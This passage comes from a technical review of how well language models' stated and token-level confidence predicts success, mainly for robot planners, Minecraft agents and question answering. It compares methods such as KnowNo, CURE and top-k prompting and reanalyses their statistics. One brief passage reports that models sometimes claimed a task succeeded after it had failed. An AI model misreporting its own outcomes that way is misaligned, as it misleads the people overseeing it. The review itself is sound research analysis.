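If the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a first digit of 9 and 0.2 to a first digit of 8, the average first digit is 8.8. With a second digit of 5, the confidence is 88 + 5 = 93%. On the film reviews, this averaging increased the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630. An operator who wanted at least 98% accuracy then had to reject 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the finer values mostly gave the operator more thresholds to choose from.

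### Other ways of asking, other models

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) supports getting several answers in one reply. Combining several self-reported confidences lowered average confidence by 20 to 50 points and raised AUROC on a reading test from 0.573 to more than 0.72. AUROCs typically differed by only about 0.03 between answers from one reply and answers from separate replies. On grade-school arithmetic, however, token probability ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.838.

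Results comparing stated confidences with token probabilities have become more mixed since 2023. *Instinct vs. Reflection* uses multiple-choice questions about images. On one general test, GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for its stated confidences, though the stated confidences were slightly better calibrated. But on a harder test of professional knowledge, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC of 0.57 with token probabilities and 0.72 with stated confidences. Qwen3's stated confidences also ranked answers better than its token probabilities did on the Amazon labelling tasks.

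The choice of model can matter more than the choice of prompt. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) compared three prompts, including chain-of-thought and self-reflection, on models with and without specific training in reasoning. On reasoning problems, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning had the lowest ECE. On factual questions, the smaller reasoning models were worse calibrated than ordinary chat models. Both results held across the three prompts. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* also reports better uncertainty estimates on reasoning tasks than on knowledge tasks. It adds that well-calibrated confidence scores do not necessarily rank correct answers above wrong ones.

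Some models no longer show the severe overconfidence seen in 2023. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069, and both were right about 76% of the time. Their makers have since released newer models. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones, since its Brier score was 0.103 and stating 76% for every answer would have given it 0.182. Its low ECE therefore wasn't only the result of accuracy rising to match a fixed confidence. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, had an ECE of 0.344 and a Brier score of 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%.

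The choice of questions matters as much. Using the same vanilla approach, Wu and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.6% for DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions and 52.7% on SimpleQA. The model's accuracy fell from 92% on the exam questions to 30% on SimpleQA, but its confidence fell much less.

Three of the 2023 findings have held up best: top-k prompting improves calibration, stated numbers cluster, and reasoning only weakly affects ranking. The advantage of self-probing has not held up, and the advantage of consistency depends on the task. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Merdjanovska and colleagues tested multi-step prompting, so the evidence for it on questions still comes mainly from GPT-3.5.

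### From answers to plans

Xiong and colleagues restricted their study to questions with a single correct answer. None of their question sets includes anything like the robot task with two possible drawers, so a model could do well on all of them without being able to recognise an ambiguous request.

Top-k's results are the riskiest to carry over from question answering to planning. On questions, lower stated confidence was closer to accuracy because the models had been far too sure of a single answer. When any of several actions would work, lower confidence makes good plans look doubtful, and the robot asks unnecessary questions.

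The calibration gain from chain-of-thought should carry over to planning only to the extent that reasoning produces better plans. Much of it may carry over when a task has many steps that depend on each other, but chain-of-thought won't help with the two drawers.

Answers to questions are also easier to mark than plans. Tian and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had another language model compare each answer with the key. People checked 200 of these judgements for Wu and colleagues and agreed with all of them. A plan has no such key, and its success also depends on execution, which these benchmarks leave out.

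## The five methods on simulated robot tasks

Yin and colleagues tested all five prompts on two sets of robot tasks. Top-k and multi-step prompting scored highest on one set and lowest on the other, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### A kitchen and a tabletop

Ren and colleagues built both sets of tasks for KnowNo. In the kitchen tasks, three objects are on a counter near some drawers, bins, a microwave and a stove. Some instructions are clear ("Bring me a Coke") and some are indirect ("I want a healthy fruit to munch on"). Others could refer to either of two drawers, could lead to something unsafe, or depend on what "it" refers to. The kitchen planner was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Yin and colleagues don't name a simulator for the kitchen, so success probably means that the planner chose an accepted action.

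In the tabletop tasks, a robot arm in the physics simulator PyBullet moves three blocks and three bowls, colored blue, green and yellow. Yin and colleagues considered these tasks simpler and used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues made the instructions vague in three ways. "The cyan receptacle" is an odd name for the blue bowl but has only one meaning. "A few blocks" means either two or three. "Next to the green bowl" can mean any of four sides, and the imagined user has one of them in mind. If every meaning is equally likely, a planner that understands language perfectly will succeed about 100%, 50% and 25% of the time, respectively.

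### KnowNo's cutoff

KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide which of its lettered options are plausible enough to keep. The procedure has three steps:

1. In each of N calibration scenarios, take the probability f that the model gave to the right option, and compute the score 1 − f. A high score means that the model found the right option unlikely.
2. Sort the scores. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, let q be the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, this is the 341st smallest score.
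3. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.85, the cutoff is 0.15. If the model gives the Coke 50%, the Sprite 40% and the apple 2%, both drinks pass the cutoff, so the robot asks. If the Coke gets 90% and the Sprite 8%, only the Coke passes, so the robot brings it.

The method drops the right option only if its score is higher than q, which happens at most 15% of the time when new scenarios resemble the old ones. The right option is therefore kept at least 85% of the time, averaged over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues tighten the cutoff so that the 85% holds for 99% of such sets. The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are bad, but the robot then asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B. KnowNo still reached its 85% target with GPT-3.5 but needed help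 in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

Ren and colleagues score a plan with several steps by the lowest probability given to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

Yin and colleagues leave out KnowNo's conformal step and use the probability of the most likely letter as its confidence. This is reasonable for their purpose, since a cutoff doesn't affect how tasks rank. It also means that comparing the KnowNo row with the others directly compares token probability with stated confidence.

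### CURE's trained estimates

CURE passes the scene, the instruction and the finished plan through an 8B Llama model and takes the model's internal activations at the last token, a long list of numbers that represents the task. A small network learns from labelled examples to predict from these numbers whether the instruction is ambiguous and whether the plan succeeded. For ambiguous instructions, it trains only on the ambiguity label.

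CURE uses random network distillation to measure how familiar a task is. One network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to reproduce its output on known tasks. The second network usually does worse on tasks unlike those it trained on, so the distance between the two outputs measures how unfamiliar a task is.

With the weights that the researchers chose, the uncertainty is

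U = 1 − (1 − 0.6 × A_amb) × p + 30 × A_sim

A plan with an estimated success rate p of 0.9 and an unfamiliarity A_sim of 0.001 has an uncertainty of 0.13 if the instruction is clear (A_amb = 0) and 0.67 if it is ambiguous (A_amb = 1).

### The scores

The AUROC column below is calculated from SR-HR-AUC, as (1 + SR-HR-AUC) ÷ 2. These are the kitchen results:

| Method | Spearman | SR-HR-AUC | AUROC |
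|---|---|---|---|
| Self-probing | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.56 |
| Vanilla | 0.221 | 0.236 | 0.62 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.247 | 0.273 | 0.64 |
| Multi-step | 0.247 | 0.297 | 0.65 |
| Top-k | 0.254 | 0.286 | 0.64 |
| KnowNo | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.70 |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.77 |

And these are the tabletop results:

| Method | Spearman | SR-HR-AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.155 | 0.146 | 0.57 |
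| Multi-step | 0.161 | 0.192 | 0.60 |
| Self-probing | 0.282 | 0.301 | 0.65 |
| KnowNo | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.68 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.312 | 0.320 | 0.66 |
| Vanilla | 0.328 | 0.293 | 0.65 |
| CURE | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.87 |

All five prompts did better than chance on both sets, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.66. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well on Xiong and colleagues' questions. In the kitchen, token probability (the KnowNo row) beat every prompt. On the tabletop, it beat them on SR-HR-AUC but did worse than vanilla and chain-of-thought prompting on Spearman correlation.

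The rows may cover different plans, since each prompt can lead the planner to different actions. Yin and colleagues don't report how often each prompt's plans succeeded.

### Which differences could be chance?

The paper doesn't report the number of test tasks, but its p-values reveal it. The usual test for a correlation ρ over n tasks uses

t = ρ × √[(n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

Self-probing's kitchen correlation of 0.111 has a p-value of 0.055, which implies t = 1.93 and a sample size of about 300. Other rows in both tables give the same sample size. KnowNo instead used 400 calibration scenarios and 200 trials per method in each tabletop setting, so Yin and colleagues must have built their test sets differently.

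With 300 tasks, a correlation has a standard error of about 1/√299, or 0.058. The difference between two independent correlations has a standard error of about 0.082.

In the kitchen, vanilla, chain-of-thought, multi-step and top-k prompting are within 0.033 of each other, less than half a standard error, so their order is not established. Self-probing is 0.143 behind top-k, or 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at most. Even CURE's lead over KnowNo in the kitchen is only 1.4 standard errors. On the tabletop, CURE's lead over every other method is far too large to be chance. Vanilla prompting leads top-k by 2.1 standard errors, which is borderline because five prompts allow ten pairwise comparisons.

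The p-values in the paper test only whether each correlation differs from zero. Yin and colleagues ran two variants of CURE eleven times and found that the help curves barely changed, so CURE gives stable results when rerun, but another 300 tasks could still produce a different score.

A paired test would be sharper. All the methods faced the same tasks, and a task that misleads two of them distorts both correlations in the same direction, so part of the error cancels in the difference. If r is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is

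0.058 × √[2(1 − r)]

Top-k's lead of 0.033 over vanilla prompting in the kitchen would reach two standard errors only if r were about 0.96. That seems unlikely because the two prompts can produce different plans, but checking it requires the confidence and outcome for each task.

### Why did top-k and multi-step fall behind?

Top-k was 0.033 ahead of vanilla prompting in the kitchen and 0.173 behind it on the tabletop. That change of 0.206 is 1.8 times its standard error of about 0.116. Multi-step prompting changed by nearly as much. The reversal may be real, but a pattern noticed only after looking at the tables needs more evidence than this.

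If it is real, the planner's size is an obvious possible explanation. Top-k prompting requires several distinct plans with a probability for each, and multi-step prompting requires a chain of steps with a rating for each, so both are harder to follow than the other methods. A 70B model may manage this, while an 8B model may list near-duplicate plans or rate every step at 95%.

The ambiguity is also different, because many kitchen tasks come down to a choice between two objects, which fits easily into a short list of guesses. The problem with this explanation is that top-k should have done well on tasks like "next to the green bowl" if the model had recognised the ambiguity. That phrase has four possible meanings, and a planner that gave each one 25% would be exactly right.

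Plan length could matter too. A typical kitchen plan is one action with one object, while a tabletop plan may move two or three blocks. Moving more blocks means multiplying more step confidences. There are also more ways to write the same plan, so equivalent guesses can split the probability.

The prompts may also have differed. Yin and colleagues print only the kitchen versions. They must have changed the wording for the blocks and bowls, but they don't say how.

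They suggest that combining confidences over steps may not carry over to the tabletop tasks. That could explain the multi-step result but not the top-k result, since top-k has no steps to combine.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the planner, the tasks and probably the prompts all changed at once. Running the 70B model on the tabletop and the 8B model in the kitchen would at least separate the effect of the model from that of the tasks.

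### Ties explain why the two columns disagree

Spearman correlation and SR-HR-AUC rank the methods differently, although they should agree if the outcomes are the same and no confidences are tied. In the simulated kitchen, Yin and colleagues also tested self-probing-log, a variant of self-probing that uses the probability of "yes" as its confidence. It scores higher than ordinary self-probing on Spearman correlation (0.181 to 0.111) but lower on SR-HR-AUC (0.094 to 0.120).

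The ratio of Spearman correlation to SR-HR-AUC can suggest whether a method's scores contain ties. Without ties, the ratio is √(3y(1 − y)), where y is the success rate, and can't exceed 0.87. Ties raise it. CURE and KnowNo, whose scores should rarely tie, have ratios of 0.85 to 0.87. These ratios also suggest success rates of about 50% on the tabletop and either 40% or 60% in the kitchen, which the paper doesn't report.

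The ratio for self-probing-log is 1.93, which different success rates can't produce. If the program handled ties in the standard way, more than 90% of the tasks must have had the same confidence, perhaps because the model's probability for "yes" was so high that it rounded to 1. The paper gives no rule for ties, so the program that drew the help curve may instead have taken tied tasks in the order they were stored.

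Vanilla prompting has a ratio of 1.12 on the tabletop tasks, which would be consistent with about three-quarters of them receiving the same confidence score. If so, coarse scores would partly explain why it ranks first of the five methods on Spearman correlation, since chain-of-thought prompting and self-probing both do better on SR-HR-AUC.

Multi-step prompting has the lowest ratio in both tables, 0.83 and 0.84, which suggests that its scores rarely tied. We'd expect few ties if each score was a product of several step confidences, but not if it was a single overall confidence in multiples of five. So Yin and colleagues probably multiplied the step confidences, although a different success rate could also lower the ratio.

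### How fair is the comparison with CURE?

Unlike the prompted planners, CURE learned from labelled outcomes. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it needs such data for each set of tasks and doesn't generalise well. They don't report how many examples they used to train it, or how they kept these separate from the test tasks.

On the tabletop tasks, an estimator could score well after learning very little. One that only recognises the kind of vagueness, for instance by spotting "a few" or "next to", would have an AUROC of 0.84 if the three kinds were equally common and the planner succeeded on them 100%, 50% and 25% of the time, with no other mistakes. CURE reached 0.85 without its familiarity term and 0.87 with it. Its score is therefore about what we'd expect from an estimator that had learned which phrases lead to failure in this benchmark. That would be useful for a robot that keeps getting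 the same kinds of request, but the score is only weak evidence of how CURE would cope with new ones.

The researchers also tuned CURE in the kitchen setting, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for ambiguity and from 0 to 3,000 for unfamiliarity and keeping those that gave the best results. They don't mention using a separate set of tasks for this tuning. Choosing two weights probably inflates the score much less than the training does, but they describe no similar search for the wording of the prompts.

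One of the paper's own methods is easier to compare with the five. It asks the 70B planner to list every object and every destination that fits the instruction. The confidence is 0 if more than one object or more than one destination fits, and 1 otherwise. The method needs no training, and its Spearman correlation on the kitchen tasks was 0.433, almost as high as CURE's.

The paper's main text describes the method this way, but the appendix gives a formula that also includes CURE's trained success estimate and its familiarity term, which would make the result much less impressive. The 0.433 probably does come from the simple question. The method's SR-HR-AUC is 0.371, so the ratio between the two scores is 1.17. The appendix formula would produce finely graded values with hardly any ties, and the ratio could not then exceed 0.87. A score of only 0 or 1 could produce a ratio of 1.17 if the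 model had flagged roughly a quarter or three-quarters of the tasks.

But Spearman correlation can make a score with only two values look better than it is. Asking directly about ambiguity has an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.65 for multi-step prompting and 0.70 for KnowNo, and with 300 tasks these differences could easily be chance. It looks at least as good as asking for a percentage, and it also identifies what the robot should ask the person. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) goes further by replacing the single uncertainty score with separate signals for ambiguity, hallucination and semantic conflict, which it uses to decide, before any planning begins, whether to proceed.

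### Writing out the acceptable actions

A planner can also express uncertainty by naming every option that might be right. Ren and colleagues tested this as a baseline called Prompt Set, in which the model sees the lettered options and writes, for example, "A, C". On the tabletop tasks, they compared it with KnowNo and Binary, the baseline that labels a plan "Certain" or "Uncertain". With PaLM-2L, Prompt Set did worst, while Binary did well at some success rates. They also tried to train GPT-3 to make such judgements, but it overfitted even with thousands of examples.

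Prompt Set did much better with a stronger model. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tested it with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, some with safety risks such as putting a plastic tray in an oven. Their own method, IntroPlan, first builds a library of 400 tasks. For each task, the model is told which options are right and explains why. Given a new task, IntroPlan retrieves the three most similar examples and has the model reason in the same way before naming the acceptable options.

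| Method | Named exactly the right options | Asked although the task was clear | Wrong when it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, 85% target | 37.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Prompt Set | 73.5% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt Set with chain-of-thought | 79.0% | 10.3% | 30.8% |
| IntroPlan | 93.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo and Prompt Set had similar success rates with human help, 84.5% and 82.5%, but KnowNo asked for help on 77.5% of tasks and Prompt Set on 63%. With GPT-3.5, Prompt Set's success rate fell to 69.5%, while KnowNo still reached 84.5% by asking for help on 94% of tasks. A written list of options seems to need a capable model. Conformal prediction can make up for a weak model, but the planner then asks many unnecessary questions.

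Chain-of-thought had mixed effects. When GPT-4 acted without asking a question on the ordinary kitchen tasks, chain-of-thought lowered its error rate from 26.1% to 7.4%. But it also raised the share of clear tasks on which the robot asked a question from 11.1% to 23.8%. On tasks chosen for their safety risks, it lowered the success rate from 55% to 47% and raised the share of answers that included an unsafe option from 31% to 54%. This may be because reasoning about what a person asked for doesn't necessarily involve thinking about what could go wrong.

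These results make IntroPlan's score in the kitchen comparison surprising. Yin and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.030 and an SR-HR-AUC of 0.005, meaning that its confidence was no better than random. They suggest that its high initial success rate may be the reason, but SR-HR-AUC cancels the success rate, so a high rate can make the score noisier without systematically lowering it. The ratio of the two scores is about 6, which with standard tie handling would require practically every task to have the same confidence. That could happen if the model generates an argument for one option and then assigns that option's letter a probability of almost 1. In that case, the result reflects how Yin and colleagues reduced IntroPlan's output to a single number, since Liang and colleagues built it to produce a set of options.

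### Checking whether a step worked

Robots also need confidence estimates after they act, when they check whether a step succeeded. In *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) collected 142 images of a real robot arm after it had tried to move objects or open and close a drawer. About half showed failures. LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, judged whether each image showed the intended result. The researchers compared its stated confidence with the token probability of its answer and with entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers.

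They scored these by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers discarded. Discarding answers in random order gives a score equal to the overall accuracy, as it does with the similar measure that Tian and colleagues used.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Area, token probability | Area, entropy | Accuracy where it stated a confidence | Area, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
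| Is the expected state satisfied? | 57.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 57.1% | 0.44 |
| The same, after describing the scene | 66.0% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| Which step comes next? | 29.2% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 3.2% | 0.04 |

Ranking by token probability did better than a random order with all three prompts. Ranking by stated confidence did worse than a random order with the first two, since its areas are below the matching accuracies. LLaVA also gave a usable confidence number in only 46%, 69% and 58% of cases.

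The evidence is weaker than it looks. Token probability and entropy aren't independent successes on the first two prompts, because with only two answers, entropy depends entirely on the probability of the more likely one, so both measures rank the images in the same order. The percentages also can't come from 142 images. They fit 106, which would leave only 49 stated confidences for the first prompt. The example wording, "I am X% certain that the answer is Y", also puts the number before the answer it is meant to rate.

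Zheng and colleagues therefore used entropy on the real robot, and had it call a person when entropy was too high. Success rates on three tasks rose from 30% to 70%, 50% to 80% and 10% to 70%, with a person making 22% to 32% of the checks. Some of that gain comes from having a person answer, but how much is unclear because they didn't test calling for help equally often at random.

A planner can also be wrong about the outcome of a task without stating a confidence percentage. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared models' assessments of a finished task with the actual state of a simulated world and found that the models sometimes reported success after failing.

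### Confidence in Minecraft

Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, tested four of the five methods, or close variants of them, on agents that play the video game Minecraft. Their 30 tasks range from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond, which requires a long series of tools and materials. They call self-probing in a separate session "self-intervention", and they replaced multi-step prompting with plan-and-solve, in which the model devises a plan before it answers. The agents rated their confidence in what they saw and what they planned to do, and the researchers averaged these ratings over the steps of a task and over five attempts.

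Three models controlled the agents: GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and two smaller models trained for Minecraft, MineLLM and STEVE.

| Method | ECE, GPT-4V | AUROC, GPT-4V | AUROC, MineLLM | AUROC, STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Self-intervention | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Plan-and-solve | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
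| Top-k | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Chain-of-thought prompting had the highest AUROC on every model, and vanilla prompting had the lowest. Reasoning helped much more here than in the question-answering studies or in the kitchen. But the sample is small. If each task contributes one averaged confidence, there are only 30 data points, and an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1. Counting all 150 attempts separately reduces the standard error to about 0.05, but attempts at the same task are not independent.

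Some of the ranking also comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones. The appendix to *Uncertainty in Action* reports a further run of GPT-4V with longer episodes, split by difficulty:

| Method | Success rate, easy / medium / hard | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 84% / 52% / 17% | 0.26 / 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.76 / 0.54 / 0.58 |
| Self-intervention | 92% / 44% / 12% | 0.26 / 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.51 / 0.52 |
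| Chain-of-thought | 94% / 54% / 18% | 0.11 / 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.78 / 0.58 / 0.68 |
| Plan-and-solve | 82% / 48% / 18% | 0.12 / 0.22 / 0.32 | 0.80 / 0.55 / 0.71 |
| Top-k | 74% / 32% / 8% | 0.32 / 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.47 / 0.49 |

Chain-of-thought prompting's AUROC was 0.83 over all tasks but 0.78 or lower within each difficulty level. On medium tasks, no method did much better than chance. Self-intervention lost its advantage over vanilla prompting. Top-k beat vanilla prompting on both ECE and AUROC in the main experiment, but here it had the worst ECE and AUROC at every level. Longer episodes alone don't seem enough to explain that.

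The ECE figures show that GPT-4V was sometimes underconfident and sometimes overconfident. With vanilla prompting, it succeeded on 84% of easy tasks, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.16 of its ECE of 0.26, and the rest must come from underconfidence. It succeeded on 17% of hard tasks, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.17 of its ECE of 0.33, and the rest must come from overconfidence. GPT-4V was too unsure of finding a pig and too sure of obtaining a diamond, so raising or lowering all its confidence scores would not fix both errors.

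The agent also completed fewer game tasks with top-k than with vanilla prompting. Its success rate fell from 52% to 32% on medium tasks and from 17% to 8% on hard ones, so an engineer who adopted top-k for better confidence estimates could get worse plans.

Yu and colleagues also separated the agent's confidence in what it saw from its confidence in its reasoning. With vanilla prompting, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.79 for what it saw and 0.71 for its reasoning. Combining the ratings over time gave 0.76, although the same method scores 0.69 in the main results. Extra exploration helped more. When the agent sampled alternative actions, reinterpreted the scene and considered hypothetical changes to it, GPT-4V's AUROC with the vanilla prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.83. That matches chain-of-thought prompting but requires many more calls to the model.

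## Experiments that change one part of the elicitation

When top-k and vanilla prompting score differently on robot tasks, the cause could be the list of alternatives, a change in the plans, or a model too small to follow the longer instructions. Other experiments come closer to changing one element at a time. Most use question-answering or programming tasks, so they test the ideas behind the five prompts more directly than they test the robot prompts themselves.

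### Reasoning before the number

The idea behind chain-of-thought prompting is that a model will judge its confidence better if it works through the problem first. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, are a stronger test of this idea than a prompt that adds a few sentences. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same size and family. Both groups had to reason about the question, then about their confidence, and finally choose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on all three metrics (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons.

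Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Qwen3-32B should have provided the cleanest comparison because it can answer with its thinking mode on or off. But the paper prints the same sixteen figures for Qwen3 in thinking mode as for a different model, QwQ, so at least one set must be a copying mistake. In another experiment that holds the model fixed, Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary models three examples of a reasoning model's thinking to imitate. ECE fell every time, and AUROC rose by about 0.10 on average. But the ordinary models started from lower scores here than in the main comparison, and the average AUROC gain over their main scores is only about 0.05.

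To find out which part of the thinking helps, Yoon and colleagues removed one element at a time from a reasoning model's text, using GPT-4.1 for the finer edits, and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA:

| Text the model saw | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
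| All its reasoning | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the passages in which the model tried other answers or changed its mind left only the arguments for its final answer. This made ECE about as bad as with no reasoning at all, although accuracy hardly changed. AUROC worsened less, so even one-sided reasoning helped the model rank its answers. Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking. On TriviaQA, it then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right while those at 65% were not.

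The original reason for chain-of-thought prompting needs qualifying, because reasoning improves calibration mainly when the model seriously considers that its answer might be wrong. Asking the model to reason about its confidence added little, even though this seems more direct.

### Does longer reasoning help?

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort on five question sets. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but average calibration improved in their tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got clearly worse.

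The evidence for growing overconfidence comes partly from questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This rise is bad for a robot that acts whenever its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. It would make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones only if confidence rose less on the questions the models got right. Mei and colleagues didn't measure AUROC, which would test this ranking.

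Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a larger effect on a different measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash read statements from the UN's climate reports and guessed whether the scientists had marked them as low, medium, high or very high confidence. Its guesses were 6% too high on average without thinking and 21.3% too high with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens. But Gemini was estimating how sure climate scientists are, not how likely its own guess was to be right, and a model could misjudge the first while still reporting low confidence in its guess.

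More reasoning effort made little difference in a test of newer models. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models also gave a range for each estimate that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort. Higher effort made the ranges wider, which indicates less confidence, but they did not contain the true value significantly more often. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku.

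*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) also argues, based on 47 trick questions, that long reasoning causes overconfidence. Its figures can't all be right, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The paper reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every length of reasoning, but it reports an ECE of only 0.015 at the longest.

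The better studies conflict less than they seem to. Yoon and colleagues mostly compare models that explore alternatives with models that don't, whereas the studies by Mei, Lacombe, Hobor and their colleagues give more time to models that already reason. Yoon and colleagues also tried this by adding "Wait," when a model had finished thinking, and calibration did not reliably improve. The type of question also matters. More time helped on GPQA, where it led to better answers, but on SimpleQA the models may just have used it to write longer arguments for facts they didn't know.

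The choice of prompt may matter less for reasoning models than it did in 2023. Mei and colleagues tested vanilla, chain-of-thought, multi-step and top-k prompting (with k = 5) on four reasoning models and found similar accuracy and calibration with each prompt. A reasoning model generates a chain of thought even when given a vanilla prompt, which removes most of the difference between vanilla and chain-of-thought prompting.

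These models may also have better information about their answers than their stated numbers reflect. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts from a reasoning model's internal activity whether its answer is right, then used its predictions to train the model's stated confidence. The paper reports that the ECE of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on questions like those used in training. The ECE also fell from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds of question, which is more impressive because the training could not simply have taught the model its average success rate on those questions.

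### Considering alternatives

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* takes top-k prompting further by asking for every possible answer, with probabilities that add up to 100%. For open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above". The researchers compared this with asking for a single confidence and with asking for two guesses, letting the model reason first each time. They also tried the full list without requiring a total, then had a program divide each number by the sum.

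Each cell below gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1, multiple choice | GPT-4.1, open-ended | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | Qwen3-4B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence | 0.648, 0.263 | 0.679, 0.277 | 0.658, 0.425 | 0.645, 0.630 |
| Two guesses | 0.734, 0.178 | 0.705, 0.186 | 0.655, 0.393 | 0.640, 0.570 |
| All answers, no required total | 0.680, 0.223 | 0.733, 0.175 | 0.629, 0.391 | 0.693, 0.435 |
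| The same, divided by the total | 0.750, 0.109 | 0.674, 0.125 | 0.645, 0.145 | 0.636, 0.302 |
| All answers, model makes them total 100% | 0.760, 0.136 | 0.718, 0.100 | 0.670, 0.202 | 0.681, 0.331 |

Comparing the first and third rows separates the effect of considering alternatives from the effect of making the numbers add up. On open-ended questions, listing alternatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 for both models and lowered ECE considerably. On multiple-choice questions, where the prompt already contains the alternatives, ECE fell only slightly, and AUROC rose for one model and fell for the other. These results give some support to the idea that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence when the model must come up with them itself, as a planner usually does.

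Requiring the model's confidences to add up to a set total accounted for most of the effect on multiple-choice questions. Dividing the confidences by their sum afterwards usually gave an even lower ECE than this requirement, but always a lower AUROC. This suggests that the requirement makes the model compare the answers with each other, which dividing afterwards can't do. Removing the "None of the above" option lowered Qwen's AUROC on open-ended questions from 0.681 to 0.597.

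With two more models included, asking for two guesses lowered ECE in all eight comparisons with asking for a single confidence, but raised AUROC in only four. Asking for the full distribution improved both metrics in all eight, raising AUROC by 0.04 on average. Raising k above two in ordinary top-k brought no substantial improvement.

Asking for a distribution worked worse than asking for one confidence on olympiad mathematics. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%, and its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653. The researchers attribute this to calculations leading to one result, which leaves few natural alternatives. Choosing between two drinks is more like an open-ended question, but a long sequence of block movements might have the same problem.

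Training reduced the differences between prompts. The researchers rewarded models with

reward = y − (c − y)²

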